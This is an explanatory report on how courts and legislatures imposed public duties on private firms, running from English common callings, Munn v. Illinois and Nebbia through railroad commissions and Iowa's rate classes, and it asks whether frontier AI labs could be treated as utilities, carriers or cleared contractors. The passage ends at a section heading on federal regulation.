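# How private firms became quasi-public: railroads, telegraph, the Bell System, defense contractors and what their history means for frontier AI labs

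## What it means for a private firm to have public duties

Most American businesses can, within broad limits, choose their customers, set their own prices and close when they like. Railroads, telephone companies, electric utilities and weapons makers have less freedom. They mostly belong to private shareholders, but courts, legislatures and agencies have required them to serve the general public, publish their rates, pass inspections or guard secrets. Lawyers call such firms quasi-public, and this report uses the term for any privately owned firm that the law holds to special public duties. The shareholders still own the property and keep whatever profit the duties leave them.

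The American government has given private firms public duties in several industries, for reasons that often had little in common. Since 2023, lawmakers have been asking whether the companies that build the most capable AI systems should have such duties too. The older cases help with that question only if a few terms are kept distinct, because "treat them like a utility" can mean very different things.

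### Whom the firm owes

A common carrier is a firm that offers to carry goods, people or messages for everyone and must serve all on fair terms. It owes these duties to would-be customers as well as existing ones. The federal communications statute defines a common carrier circularly, as "any person engaged as a common carrier for hire", so judges have turned to the common law, the rules that English and American courts built up case by case. In *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission* (1976), a dispute over who could regulate two-way services on cable television systems, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the status rests on a "quasi-public character", which comes from undertaking to carry for everyone "indifferently". A firm that decides customer by customer whom to serve, and on what terms, is not a common carrier, but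 a firm whose service only a few people could use may be one if it serves all of them. The court applied this test to each activity rather than to the whole company, so a cable operator could be a common carrier in one line of its business and an ordinary firm in the rest.

Railroads are the standard example of private firms with public duties. Under the U.S. Code's *Common carrier transportation, service, and rates*, a railroad must provide service "on reasonable request", though the U.S. Department of Agriculture notes that shippers and railroads still dispute what "reasonable" means. Ray's *Off the Rails*, a history of the doctrine, traces the duty back long before railroads, to the "public callings" of English law. Carriers and innkeepers in these callings came to have a duty to serve all who applied and a strict duty of care. Courts reasoned that travelers and people shipping goods were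 vulnerable, and that carriers and innkeepers had every chance to exploit them.

A public utility is a firm that supplies an essential service, usually water or electricity. A commission supervises its prices and quality and decides which firms may enter the market. Customers benefit from the service, but the firm answers to the commission from year to year. The Texas Legislature's *Public Utility Regulatory Act* describes utilities as traditionally "by definition monopolies in the areas they serve", and regulation by public agencies as a "substitute for competition".

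Why some firms become utilities and others don't is less settled than the Texas wording suggests. Ray explains it as a bargain in which the state lets a company take land by eminent domain (compulsory purchase), run lines along public streets or hold a legal monopoly, and the company owes service to all in return. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, reads the courts before the 1930s as asking, roughly, whether the product was a necessity and whether one firm could supply it most cheaply. The courts' own phrase, dating from *Munn v. Illinois* in 1877, was a business "affected with a public interest", meaning a private business whose prices the state may regulate. Ray thinks that judgment stretched the idea far past its origins. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, doubts that there was ever a checklist. On this view, lawmakers worked by family resemblance, looking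 for services that feed into many other activities and for markets where competition works badly because one firm is cheapest, the service gains value as more people join it, or customers find it hard to switch.

A cleared contractor is a company the government has approved to hold classified information. It owes its special duties to the government as a buyer. It need not serve the public, and no commission sets the prices it charges ordinary customers. The government approves the company as well as its staff. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acronyms and Definitions* defines a contractor as an entity for which a security agency has made a favorable "entity eligibility determination", a finding more commonly known by its older name, facility clearance.

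### Trigger, threshold, designation, duty

People arguing about whether a firm "should be a utility" often fail to distinguish four things. The trigger is the event or condition that led the government to act. The threshold is the line, often a number, that determines which firms the rule covers. The designation is the judgment, statute, order or contract that gives a firm its status. The duty is what the firm must do from then on.

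Facility clearance is a convenient example because each part is visible. The trigger is the government's need for work that requires a company to see classified information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the company can't start the process itself and needs a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it. The threshold is a set of non-numerical tests. The company must exist under American law, be located in the United States or its territories, have a record of integrity and lawful conduct, and put people who can hold clearances in its top management and security posts. It must also pass the test of foreign ownership, control or influence, which covers whether foreign interests could steer it. Designation is the security agency's formal finding that the company is eligible.

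When the Department of Defense (2020) turned its security manual for contractors into a regulation, it required contractors to protect classified information from unauthorized disclosure and required their cleared staff to file reports under a government-wide directive. If a company can't or won't protect the material, the agency may revoke its clearance, and the company must return the material or dispose of it as instructed.

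The parts do not always come in that order. The D.C. Circuit held that a firm becomes a common carrier through its practice of serving everyone, whether or not a statute requires it to. A judge who calls such a firm a carrier is recognizing what it already does. A company can therefore avoid the label by choosing its customers one at a time.

Triggers for public duties fall into four kinds. Market power, the one economists have studied most, means that customers have nowhere else to go, so the firm can overcharge them, favor some over others or let service decline. An accident is harm that has already happened, such as a boiler explosion or a train collision. War or state need arises when the government wants something that private firms make, and it often has to share secrets with them to get it. Dangerous capability means that something a firm can make or do could cause large-scale harm,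 whether or not it already has.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest older case of the last kind. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a security agency that clears a company for ordinary classified information must make a further assessment when a category of information has extra requirements. One such category is Restricted Data, which includes the design of nuclear weapons. The concern is that someone could use the information to build one.

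The evidence for these triggers varies considerably in quality. Both sides can examine records of rates and accidents, but there are no such records for a capability that nobody has misused. Regulators then have to rely on tests and forecasts, which leave more room for honest disagreement and for exaggeration.

The stated reason for regulating an industry is not necessarily the real one. Joskow warns against assuming that regulation exists because a market failed. Interest groups shape these laws, and Congress and the states have at times regulated prices in industries that show no sign of natural monopoly, such as trucking, sometimes keeping prices up. Conversely, nobody has wanted a regulated legal monopoly to distribute food, though Joskow points out that it is at least as essential as electricity.

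The public duties of a private firm can include service, safety, and security. A service duty requires the firm to accept all customers, charge reasonable and nondiscriminatory rates, and keep the service running. A safety duty requires it to prevent accidents and large-scale harm, and a security duty requires it to keep secrets from adversaries. One firm can owe all three, and they can conflict. For example, a carrier may not choose its customers, but a cleared contractor must check who has access to its work.

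### Natural monopoly

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more can. *Regulating Natural Monopolies*, an OpenStax textbook chapter, uses the example of water. Four or five companies could each lay pipes under the same city so that every household could choose its supplier, but this would be very expensive.

Suppose the pipes cost a fixed 100 and each unit of water costs 1 to deliver. One company supplying 100 units spends 100 + 100 = 200, or 2 per unit. If two companies each lay pipes and supply 50 units, each spends 100 + 50 = 150, so the same 100 units cost 300, or 3 per unit. Even if both companies are well run, they spend an extra 100 on the second set of pipes.

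Joskow gives the general condition. If C(q) is what it costs a firm to produce a quantity q, and the market wants a total of Q, there is a natural monopoly when

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₖ)

for every way of dividing Q among k firms. In the example C(q) = 100 + q, so k firms together spend 100k + Q, and each added rival costs another 100. Average cost, 100/q + 1, keeps falling as a firm grows.

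Falling average cost is enough to satisfy the condition, but a market can also satisfy it while average cost is rising. In Joskow's example, a firm's total cost of producing q units is 1 + q². Its average cost rises once output passes 1, but one firm can still supply the market more cheaply than two until output reaches the square root of 2, about 1.4. If demand grows past that point, two firms become cheaper, whereas the water company above would remain the cheapest supplier at any size.

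Competition fails here because of sunk costs, meaning money spent on things that have little value in any other use or place. Once both water companies have buried their pipes, each gains from any sale at a price above 1, the cost of delivering a unit, so they undercut each other until the price is close to 1. At that price, sales cover delivery but contribute nothing toward the pipes. Eventually one company gives up, and the survivor can charge what people will bear. If they would still buy 80 units at a price of 5, it earns 400 against costs of 180. A newcomer could still stay away, because its arrival would restart the price war and it would probably never recover the 100 it spent on pipes. Joskow reports that this pattern recurred among early electricity distributors, railroads and urban transit lines, and more recently among cable television companies.

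If the pipes could be dug up and resold at full price, any price above 2 would tempt a rival to enter for a quick profit, and that threat alone would keep a single firm's price at 2. The economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig worked out this theory of "contestable markets" in 1982. Joskow calls it an intellectual diversion, useful mainly for showing how much sunk costs matter, since they are a large share of total costs in railroads, power and telephones. The natural monopoly case for regulating prices and entry therefore requires both large economies of scale and long-lived sunk costs, not just a single firm in the market.

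Antitrust law does not deal well with natural monopolies. Having a monopoly is not in itself illegal under American law, and a firm that won because it was cheapest may have done nothing wrong. Splitting it up would bring back duplicate infrastructure, such as a second set of pipes.

Price regulation is the usual alternative. Ideally, a commission would set the price at 1, the cost of one more unit, so that nobody who values water at more than that goes without. But the company would then lose its fixed cost of 100 and, without a public subsidy, would close. The practical target is therefore the average cost, 2, which covers all the company's costs, including a normal return to investors. Commissions also monitor quality and investment, keep out rivals that would only add cost, and sometimes let high charges to one group pay for service to another, such as rural customers.

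For decades regulators used cost-plus pricing, which added a normal profit to whatever the company had spent and so gave it little reason to spend less. In the 1980s and 1990s some switched to price caps, which fix the price for a few years and let the company keep any savings, but regulators could set the cap badly. Regulators can also push prices too low. Once the pipes are in the ground, a commission could force the price down to 1, and the company would keep pumping because it still covered its running costs, but no investor would pay for the next set of pipes. Joskow therefore treats court review, and the constitutional rule against taking property without just compensation, as part of what makes the system work. The indirect costs of bad regulation can be very large, and they must be weighed against the costs of leaving the monopoly alone.

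The idea of natural monopoly has lost some of its influence. McNish, in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, observes that no new technology has earned the label since the 1930s, and argues for reviving it for particular assets or services rather than whole companies. Whether machine learning qualifies is disputed.

### Frontier labs

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyze and hold a conversation rather than do one fixed task. The usual American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, through its Google DeepMind division. A model that counted as frontier two years ago may be ordinary now, and a company can leave the group just because others train better models. That makes frontier labs harder to define in law than railroad operators. The term also excludes most of the AI industry,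 including chip makers and the many firms that build products on other companies' models.

People ask whether frontier AI labs are quasi-public partly because the labs invite the comparison. Sitaraman quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicting a future in which "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water", and notes that commentators in outlets as different as *Jacobin* and Reuters have proposed the public utility framework. Altman's remark concerns how people will buy AI, and a company can charge by usage without being obliged to serve anyone.

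Some reasons for public duties, such as the danger of a technology, have nothing to do with prices. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. State need is another reason, since the Defense Department has bought AI from these companies. People worried about access to AI may want quite different duties from people worried about its theft or misuse. Even on the question of regulating AI as a utility, Sitaraman asks separately which layers of the industry warrant regulation and which of the old regulatory tools suits each layer.

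## How courts decided which businesses owed public duties, to 1934

In 1348 a ferryman on the River Humber, in northern England, overloaded his boat with horses, and a customer's mare died. The customer sued in the King's Bench, one of the royal courts, but his complaint fitted none of the usual kinds of lawsuit. He didn't have the sealed document needed to sue over a broken promise of this sort, and the ferryman hadn't used force, which a suit over an injury required. The judge found for him anyway, reasoning that overloading the boat was itself the wrong. Ray treats the case as a turning point, because plaintiffs could afterwards sue people who had taken on a task and done it badly.

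Normally the customer still had to show that the tradesman had made him a specific promise. Courts waived this for the common callings, trades that people practiced for the public. A common carrier, innkeeper, tailor or surgeon owed every customer careful work because he offered his services to everyone, a practice lawyers call "holding out". In 1441 a court dismissed a suit over a horse killed by medicine because the owner had shown neither that the horse doctor practiced for the public nor that he had made a specific promise.

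The duty to serve everyone applied to fewer trades than the duty to take care. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century commentator on English law, wrote that an innkeeper who hangs out a sign undertakes to lodge all travelers. Scholars dispute whether the duty ever applied to tailors and surgeons, but by the late seventeenth century courts were applying it to carriers. As the ordinary law of negligence developed, the other trades dropped out of the category, leaving innkeepers and carriers, who were also liable for lost goods almost regardless of fault.

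Courts settled the hard cases about inns out of concern for vulnerable travelers. In 1835 an English court rejected an innkeeper's excuse that a guest had arrived after midnight, because travelers most need a room late at night. In 1849 a Georgia court refused to treat a health resort as an inn, because its guests came for a season and could settle terms beforehand. The duty came from what the owner offered to the public, and Ray finds no evidence that courts ever excused an innkeeper because there was another inn nearby.

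### Hale's wharf and the London docks

A separate line of thought, about prices, began with Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English chief justice who wrote a treatise on ports. Hale wrote that a man who puts up a wharf or a crane for his own profit may charge whatever he and his customers agree. But if everyone landing goods must use that wharf, because the king has licensed only that one or because a new port has no other, the owner may take only reasonable charges. The wharf is then, in Hale's phrase, "affected with a public interest", and is no longer a matter of private right alone.

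The English judges applied this in *Allnutt v. Inglis* (1810). The London Dock Company had the only warehouses where importers could lawfully store wine before paying duty on it, and it claimed the right to charge any rent it liked. Lord Ellenborough, the chief justice, agreed that owners may ordinarily set their own prices, but held that a company with such a monopoly must offer its service on reasonable terms. This obligation came from the company's legal privilege, and Ellenborough added that the company might be free to set its own prices again if the Crown allowed other warehouses to store the wine. He also called the company's position a "virtual monopoly", a phrase American judges later used for firms with no such privilege.

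### The Chicago grain elevators

By the 1870s Chicago was the greatest grain market in the world. Grain came in by rail and water from seven or eight western states, and most of it left by lake for the East. It passed through elevators, steam-powered warehouses that stood between the river harbor and the railroad tracks and held from 300,000 to 1,000,000 bushels each. The operators mixed different owners' grain by grade and issued receipts that the owners could sell. In 1874 the city had fourteen elevators with about thirty owners, but nine firms controlled them all. The firms agreed on storage rates each year and published them in the newspapers in January.

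Price was only one of the complaints. Kens (2013) recounts in *The United States Supreme Court and Business Elites* that shippers accused the elevators of underweighing their grain, and traders accused them of overstating their stocks and refusing inspection. Overstated stocks mattered because, according to American Heritage, merchants treated elevator receipts much like banknotes. Kens finds that the strongest backer of the law that followed was the Chicago Board of Trade, whose members traded grain and wanted uniform inspection, although the law is popularly credited to the farmers' movement known as the Grange.

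Illinois's 1870 constitution declared every storehouse for hire a "public warehouse". An 1871 act applied its strictest rules to elevators that mixed different owners' grain in cities of at least 100,000 people. Their operators needed a license from a court and a $10,000 bond, and had to publish their rates and charge everyone the same. The act capped storage at 2 cents a bushel for the first thirty days and half a cent for each further fifteen days. The firms had been charging 2 cents for the first twenty days and half a cent for each further ten, so the price of sixty days' storage fell from 4 cents to 3.

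Munn & Scott, who had built their elevator in 1862, kept their old rates and took out no license. An Illinois court fined them $100. They appealed, arguing that the state was depriving them of property "without due process of law", which the Fourteenth Amendment had forbidden since 1868. In *Munn v. Illinois*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Illinois act by seven votes to two, along with a group of state laws on railroad rates. Oxford University Press's introduction to the case dates the decision to March 1, 1877.

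Chief Justice Morrison Waite began by presuming a statute valid unless it was clearly invalid. English and American legislatures had long capped the charges of ferries, carriers, bakers, millers and innkeepers, and Congress had let the city of Washington set chimney sweeps' fees in 1820. Nobody had thought that this took anyone's property, so the new amendment could not have made all price regulation unlawful. He still had to find the principle that separated businesses open to such regulation from purely private ones.

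Waite took the principle from Hale. Property becomes "clothed with a public interest", he wrote, when its use makes it "of public consequence" and affects the whole community. An owner who devotes property to such a use in effect grants the public an interest in it, and can withdraw the grant only by ending the use. The Chicago firms qualified because they stood in the "gateway of commerce" and took a toll on every bushel that passed, and because their control of the elevators might amount to a "virtual" monopoly. It did not matter that they had built the elevators before the law existed. The Court also declined to judge whether the cap was wise or the rate reasonable. The justices had to assume that any facts that could justify the law did exist, and voters who disliked the result should turn to the polls.

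Under Waite's wording, almost any large business is "of public consequence". But the elevators were a bottleneck that nine firms controlled by agreement, so a reader could take the judgment to cover only businesses like that.

Justice Stephen Field's dissent, which Justice William Strong joined, attacked the wide reading. Field wrote that a statute could not turn a private building into a public warehouse by calling it one, just as it could not turn a shoemaker's shop into a public workshop. If usefulness to the public were enough, a legislature could fix the rent of every house and the price of every book. Field thought Waite had misread the precedents. Hale was writing about wharves that the Crown had licensed or the owner had dedicated to the public, the London Dock Company had a legal monopoly, and cab drivers had the privilege of waiting on public streets. In each case the state had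 granted something and could set conditions in return, but Illinois had granted Munn & Scott nothing.

Field was mostly right about *Allnutt*. His reading of Hale is harder to defend, because Hale did mention a port that merely happens to have no other wharf. Ray answers that Hale regarded ports and their wharves as presumptively the king's property, so he was not stating a rule about private firms with market power. Illinois had conceded that no precedent expressly allowed it to regulate warehouse charges. Its lawyers argued that the common law should adjust to new conditions, and Waite acknowledged that he was extending an old principle to a new kind of business.

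Even Field accepted that the state could impose safety rules on any building, such as requiring thick walls, forbidding the storage of gunpowder or insisting on enough exits from a theater. He objected only to fixing the owner's price. Nineteenth-century lawyers did not think a state had to classify a business as public before regulating its safety, so the long argument over businesses "affected with a public interest" was mainly about service duties, above all prices.

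### From Buffalo to a village in North Dakota

In 1888 New York set its own cap of five-eighths of a cent a bushel for lifting, weighing and discharging grain in places with at least 130,000 people. A Buffalo elevator manager named Budd charged a full cent on 51,000 bushels, about $191 over the limit, and a court fined him $250. His lawyers made Field's argument that the elevator had received no privilege from the state. Buffalo had thirty or forty elevators, compared with Chicago's fourteen, and about 120 million bushels passed through the city each year.

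In *Budd v. New York* (1892) the U.S. Supreme Court stood by *Munn* and approved the reasoning of New York's highest court. The state judges had held that the power to regulate did not always require a legal monopoly or a government favor. They relied on a combination of the size of the trade, a "practical monopoly", the grain elevators' place in the chain of transport, and the benefit the elevators drew from the publicly built Erie Canal.

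North Dakota went further with an 1891 law that made grain elevators across the state public warehouses, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brass v. North Dakota ex Rel. Stoeser* (1894) summarizes it. Their owners had to post bond, charge fixed rates and insure the grain they stored. The law exempted elevators that people built only for their own grain. Norman Brass owned a single elevator at Grand Harbor, a railroad stop with fewer than a hundred people. He told the Court that Grand Harbor had two other elevators, independent and in competition with each other, and that the state had about six hundred grain elevators and warehouses.

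The farmer who sued him had raised about 4,000 bushels in 1891 and could not store it himself. According to the state court record in *State ex rel. Stoeser v. Brass*, at least half the grain grown in the county depended on elevators and warehouses in its towns and railroad stations. The justices upheld the law by a single vote. The majority reasoned that a state that could regulate elevators in a large city could also regulate them in a small one.

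That removed monopoly from the argument. The argument could still rest on the customer's need, since a farmer with a wagonload of wheat and no storage is in a weak position no matter how many elevators stand by the track, but the same could be said of someone buying bread.

In *German Alliance Insurance Company v. Lewis* (1914), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the doctrine to a business that did not depend on buildings. An insurer had challenged a Kansas law regulating fire insurance rates. Insurers have no wharf or warehouse that the public must use, and they decide case by case which risks to accept. The majority nonetheless held that the public interest could lie in the business itself, with property only its instrument, and that the legislature should decide whether rates needed regulating.

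### The Court tries to make a list

The justices were meanwhile becoming more suspicious of economic legislation. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905) they struck down a limit on bakers' working hours as an interference with freedom of contract. Macey and Richardson, in *The Public Law of Public Utilities* (2025), note the irony that Waite had named bakers among the trades that legislatures had always regulated. Price regulation survived as an exception for businesses "affected with a public interest", so a legislature's power to set a firm's prices depended on whether the firm was in that category.

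In 1920 Kansas tested the limit by declaring food, clothing, fuel and transport to be industries with a public interest. It set up a three-member "industrial court" that could fix wages, force companies to keep operating and forbid strikes. When the court ordered the Charles Wolff Packing Company, a meatpacker, to raise wages, the company sued.

In *Wolff Packing* (1923), Chief Justice William Howard Taft sorted the earlier cases into three groups. Some businesses held a public grant or franchise that carried a duty to serve. Some were in occupations that the law had treated as exceptional from the earliest times, such as innkeeping. The rest, including grain elevators and insurers, had not begun as public businesses but had "risen to be such". Taft offered no rule for recognizing this last group and admitted that one was "very difficult" to state. He insisted only that a legislature's declaration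 did not settle the matter and that judges would always review it.

Taft never decided whether meatpacking belonged on the list. He held that even if it did, compelling employers and workers to continue production went too far for a business of such modest importance. Macey and Richardson conclude that being on the list no longer subjected a business to a fixed set of powers. Courts would weigh each duty separately, so they might allow a price cap on a firm but reject compulsory arbitration.

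Nine years later, in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), the justices struck down an Oklahoma law that required a license to make and sell ice. They reasoned that a farmer had to use the local gristmill or cotton gin, whereas people could make ice at home. They also worried that licensing would create the monopolies that regulation was supposed to control. The Court had treated Oklahoma's regulation of cotton gins more favorably. Macey and Richardson cannot see what distinguishes the two, and neither could many lawyers at the time. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, as he often did in these cases, arguing that the choice belonged mainly to the state legislature.

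### Milk

Milk prices collapsed in the Depression, and in 1933 New York gave a state board power over the industry. The board set a minimum retail price of nine cents a quart. Leo Nebbia, a grocer in Rochester, sold two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread for eighteen cents, and the state convicted him. Unlike the Chicago law, which had protected customers from high prices, this one protected farmers by keeping prices up.

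In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the state's lawyers did not ask the justices to abandon the old test. They argued that milk passed it because milk was a necessity, tended toward natural monopoly and was sold by dealers who used the public roads. A majority of five rejected that argument but still upheld the law. They agreed that the dairy industry was not a public utility in the accepted sense, had no monopoly and depended on no franchise. But they held that there was "no closed class or category" of businesses affected with a public interest. "Affected with a public interest" meant only that a legislature had an adequate reason to control an industry for the public good. Judges would ask only whether the law was arbitrary or discriminatory.

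### Whether there was ever one test

There are four competing explanations for these cases. A business may owe public duties because the state granted it something, it offered to serve everyone, it has a monopoly, or it sells something people can't do without. The table compares each explanation with what the courts decided.

| Case | Outcome | State grant | Open to all | Monopoly | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
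| *Allnutt* (1810), dock warehouses | Reasonable charges required | Yes | Yes | Yes, by law | For importers |
| *Munn* (1877), Chicago elevators | Law upheld | No | Yes | Yes, in practice | Yes |
| *Budd* (1892), Buffalo elevators | Law upheld | No | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| *Brass* (1894), village elevator | Law upheld | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| *German Alliance* (1914), fire insurance | Law upheld | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
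| *Wolff Packing* (1923), meatpacking | Order struck down | No | Like any seller | No | Yes |
| *New State Ice* (1932), ice | Law struck down | No | Like any seller | No | Disputed |
| *Nebbia* (1934), milk | Law upheld | No | Like any seller | No | Yes |

The state-grant test explains the London docks decision and the laws that were struck down, but none of the American laws that were upheld. The monopoly test fits the cases until Grand Harbor. The necessity test fits every law the justices upheld, but it would also have upheld the Kansas board, since people need meat at least as much as fire insurance. Holding oneself out to serve the public explains the duties of inns and carriers well, but it is too broad a test for price regulation because nearly every shop is open to all.

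Ray concludes that there were always two tests and that the trouble came from merging them. Under the first, inns and carriers owed public duties because they held themselves out as serving the public. Under the second, gas, water and similar companies owed such duties in return for state privileges. On this account, natural monopoly matters only indirectly, as a common reason for granting the privileges. Railroads passed both tests, which hid the difference, and Waite then applied Hale's phrase to firms that passed neither.

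Kens (2011), in *Property, Liberty, and the Rights of the Community*, sees much less of a break. He argues that until the late 1880s American judges presumed economic regulation was valid because it expressed the people's right to govern themselves. Delegates to the Illinois convention of 1869–70 had defended rate regulation on the same ground. If Kens is right, Waite's deference to the legislature was the traditional part of *Munn*, and the later insistence on judicial approval was new.

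Ray's precedents mostly concern duties that judges imposed without a statute, while Kens writes about what a legislature may add. A court in 1870 would probably not have ordered a Chicago elevator to cut its rates without a statute, but it could still have upheld a statute that required the cut.

Macey and Richardson think the real dispute was over whether legislatures or courts should decide. Justice Joseph Bradley, who outlined Waite's opinion for him, wanted legislatures to have the final say, and protested in 1890 when the Court gave it to judges on whether railroad rates were reasonable. Field wanted courts to enforce the line between private and public business. Both camps cited *Munn* for the next half century. Their dispute explains the confusion of the 1920s better than any of the four tests does, since judges who distrusted legislatures needed a boundary but had inherited a phrase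 that did not define one.

### After 1934

Since *Nebbia*, a legislature has not had to prove that an industry resembles a wharf or an inn before imposing prices or service duties on it. In Macey and Richardson's words, all firms became "potentially public utilities". Lawmakers may choose what triggers regulation and where to set the threshold for their own economic reasons, and courts will rarely second-guess them.

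Some limits survived, such as a utility's right to challenge a rate in court as too low. In 1935 the justices struck down a New Deal oil provision on a different ground, that Congress had handed over lawmaking power with too little guidance. They soon stopped using that rule, but Macey and Richardson argue that its general approach lasted, so that challengers now tend to dispute whether an agency has the authority to act instead of whether the business is public enough.

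Speech is the least settled exception. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large social media platforms remove posts and users, and defended them partly by calling the platforms common carriers. Ray argues that if carriers have weaker speech rights than other firms, a legislature can't take away a firm's rights just by calling it a carrier, and the old common-law tests would matter again. One federal appeals court held that a state could not force the platforms to become common carriers, while another upheld the Texas law. The Supreme Court sent both cases back in 2024, and its majority opinion did not mention common carriers.

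## Railroads become regulated carriers, 1869 to 1920

Railroads were easier to classify as public than grain elevators because they offered to carry for everyone and used eminent domain, which met both of Ray's tests. In *Chicago, B. & Q. R. Co. v. Attorney General et al*, an 1875 U.S. Circuit Court ruling on an Iowa rate law, federal judge John Dillon reasoned that providing highways is a duty of government and that a state may give this work to a company. He concluded that a railroad is therefore public as a highway, even though its tolls belong to the shareholders.

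In *Chicago, Burlington, and Quincy Railroad Company v. Iowa* (1877), Chief Justice Waite of the U.S. Supreme Court restated the carrier's old duty to serve at a reasonable price and added that courts decide what is reasonable if the legislature has not. In practice, a farmer who thought a charge too high had to sue over it afterwards. Kanazawa and Noll (1994) note in *The Origins of State Railroad Regulation* that these suits were usually heard in the farmer's own county courthouse until 1863, when Congress and the Supreme Court began moving railroad cases to federal courts. Those courts usually sat in the state capital, which was farther away, and their juries were less sympathetic.

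Between 1869 and 1920, governments began regulating railroads through permanent commissions instead of lawsuits. The first commission could only publish its opinions, but by 1920 a commission could decide what a railroad charged, where it built, whether it could close a line and how much of its profit it kept.

### The price of being nearer

Complaints about the gap between long-haul and short-haul rates drove these changes. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois* (1886) involved such a gap. The railway charged one firm $39, or 15 cents per hundred pounds, to carry a 26,000-pound carload from Peoria, Illinois, to New York City. On the same day it agreed to carry a carload of the same weight and class from Gilman to New York for $65, or 25 cents per hundred pounds, even though Gilman was on the same route and 86 miles closer to New York.

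Kanazawa and Noll explain that several railroads linked the big midwestern cities with the eastern ports, and barges on the Great Lakes and the Mississippi system competed with them when the water was open. Most country towns had one railroad and no boats. Peoria is on the Illinois River, which probably helped its shippers.

A railroad could have an ordinary business reason for the gap, though farmers took it as proof of extortion. Most of a railroad's costs stay the same however much it carries. If hauling a hundred pounds to New York adds 10 cents to those costs, Peoria's freight at 15 cents contributes 5 cents toward the track and stations, so the railroad gains by keeping it. But if everyone paid 15 cents, the railroad might never recover the cost of the line. It could comply with a law against the gap by cutting Gilman's rate, or by raising Peoria's and perhaps losing the freight to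 the river. Historians still disagree about whether regulation mostly lowered rates like Gilman's or raised rates like Peoria's.

States had already tried writing maximum rates into railroad charters and land grants, mostly in the 1850s. Shipping costs then fell, and by the late 1860s many of these maximums were too high to limit what railroads charged.

### A commission that could only recommend

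Massachusetts set up its Board of Railroad Commissioners in 1869. Crafts's *State Railroad Commissions*, an admiring account published by the *Railroad Gazette* in the 1880s, reports that Boston merchants and manufacturers wanted the board. Most railroads distrusted the idea, but their more prudent managers accepted a mild law because they expected a harsher one if they blocked it.

The governor appointed three commissioners, who could not work for a Massachusetts railroad or own its stock. They inspected the lines, demanded contracts and accounts, heard complaints and investigated accidents. If a company broke the law, they could refer it to the attorney general. If they thought a fare too high or a station inadequate, they could only tell the company in writing and report the matter to the legislature.

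Charles Francis Adams Jr., who reputedly wrote the board's law and served on the board for its first ten years, called the board "a species of lens" for focusing scattered public opinion on a company. Its advice had some force because the legislature had undisputed power to act. According to Crafts, railroads promptly followed almost every recommendation the board made on a complaint. The board also disappointed the public at times. When the legislature asked about cutting rates by statute, the commissioners advised against any general rule, since a rate that was reasonable for one line might ruin another. They proposed instead that the state take over the Fitchburg Railroad and run it as a low-priced competitor, but the legislature refused.

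The Massachusetts board's work on accounts had more influence outside the state. Railroads kept their books so differently that nobody could check a company's claim that lower rates would ruin it. Some counted new construction as a running expense. At the board's request, the legislature let it prescribe a single system of accounts, and commissioners from other states then agreed on a similar one. Massachusetts did not strengthen the board's powers over rates until 1911, according to SNAC's archival record *Massachusetts. Board of Railroad Commissioners*.

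Crafts admits that the board had advantages, since Massachusetts had reserved the right to change railroad charters and no single giant company dominated the state. Illinois created a commission in 1871, which Kanazawa and Noll count as the first permanent state agency for economic regulation. But the Caucus Blog's *Clothed with a public interest* (2020), from a legislative caucus in Illinois, recounts that the railroads and warehouses openly ignored the commission. Railroads kept putting passengers off trains for refusing to pay the fares they asked.

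Illinois tried again in 1873 with the law that reached the Supreme Court in the *Wabash* case. Under it, charging as much for a short haul as for a longer one over the same line counted as evidence of unjust discrimination. A railroad that could not rebut that evidence faced a penalty of up to $5,000 and owed the customer triple damages.

### The Granger laws and Iowa's classes

Laws like these are named after the Grange, although *The Granger Laws* points out that city merchants and shippers campaigned for them as actively as farmers did. By 1874 Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin all had such laws. They typically capped fares and freight rates and limited how far a railroad could favor one place over another.

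Iowa's law of March 1874, an early use of numerical thresholds, sorted railroads into classes by gross earnings per mile of line and set different maximum rates for each class. The table combines the earnings bands and fares in the U.S. District Court's *Chicago, R. I. & P. Ry. Co. v. Ketchum* (1913) with the freight caps in Dillon's ruling.

| Class | Gross earnings per mile, per year | Maximum fare per mile | Maximum freight rate, as a share of the standard rate |
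|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4,000 or more | 3 cents | 90% |
| B | $3,000 to under $4,000 | 3½ cents | 105% |
| C | Under $3,000 | 4 cents | 120% |

Iowa classified railroads by how busy their lines were, regardless of company size. A short line with heavy traffic could be in Class A while a much longer line through sparsely settled country was in Class C. This made economic sense because a busy line spreads the cost of its track over more freight.

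The steps between classes were large. When a railroad moved from class B to class A, its maximum fare and maximum freight rate both fell by a seventh. A railroad already charging the maximum could therefore lose revenue by attracting slightly more traffic.

The Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad argued that the classes were unfair, that its charter let it set its own rates, and that lenders had relied on those rates. Waite rejected all three arguments in his 1877 opinion. He reasoned that treating every railroad in a class alike was uniform enough, and that a single statewide rate might have been unjust. The state still had the power to regulate rates, even though it had not done so for more than twenty years. The company could have asked for a permanent limit on that power in its charter before it built, but it had not.

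The justices later let legislatures choose how to classify railroads as well. In an opinion reproduced on FindLaw, they wrote that a state could use traffic, gross or net earnings, or length of line, and they called length the simpler and more constant test. Iowa was still using its 1874 classes in 1913, though with lower fares.

The laws did not last as long in the other states. Minnesota gave a board power to set maximum rates in 1874 and took it away in 1875, leaving a single commissioner who examined the railroads' books. Wisconsin repealed its strict law in 1876. Kanazawa and Noll observe that the laws rose and fell with the Grange, which in Iowa shrank from 806 local branches per 100,000 farm people in September 1874 to 382 in July 1876. The railroads' warning that regulation would stop new construction also worked against the laws, particularly in places still hoping for a line.

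### From the states to Congress

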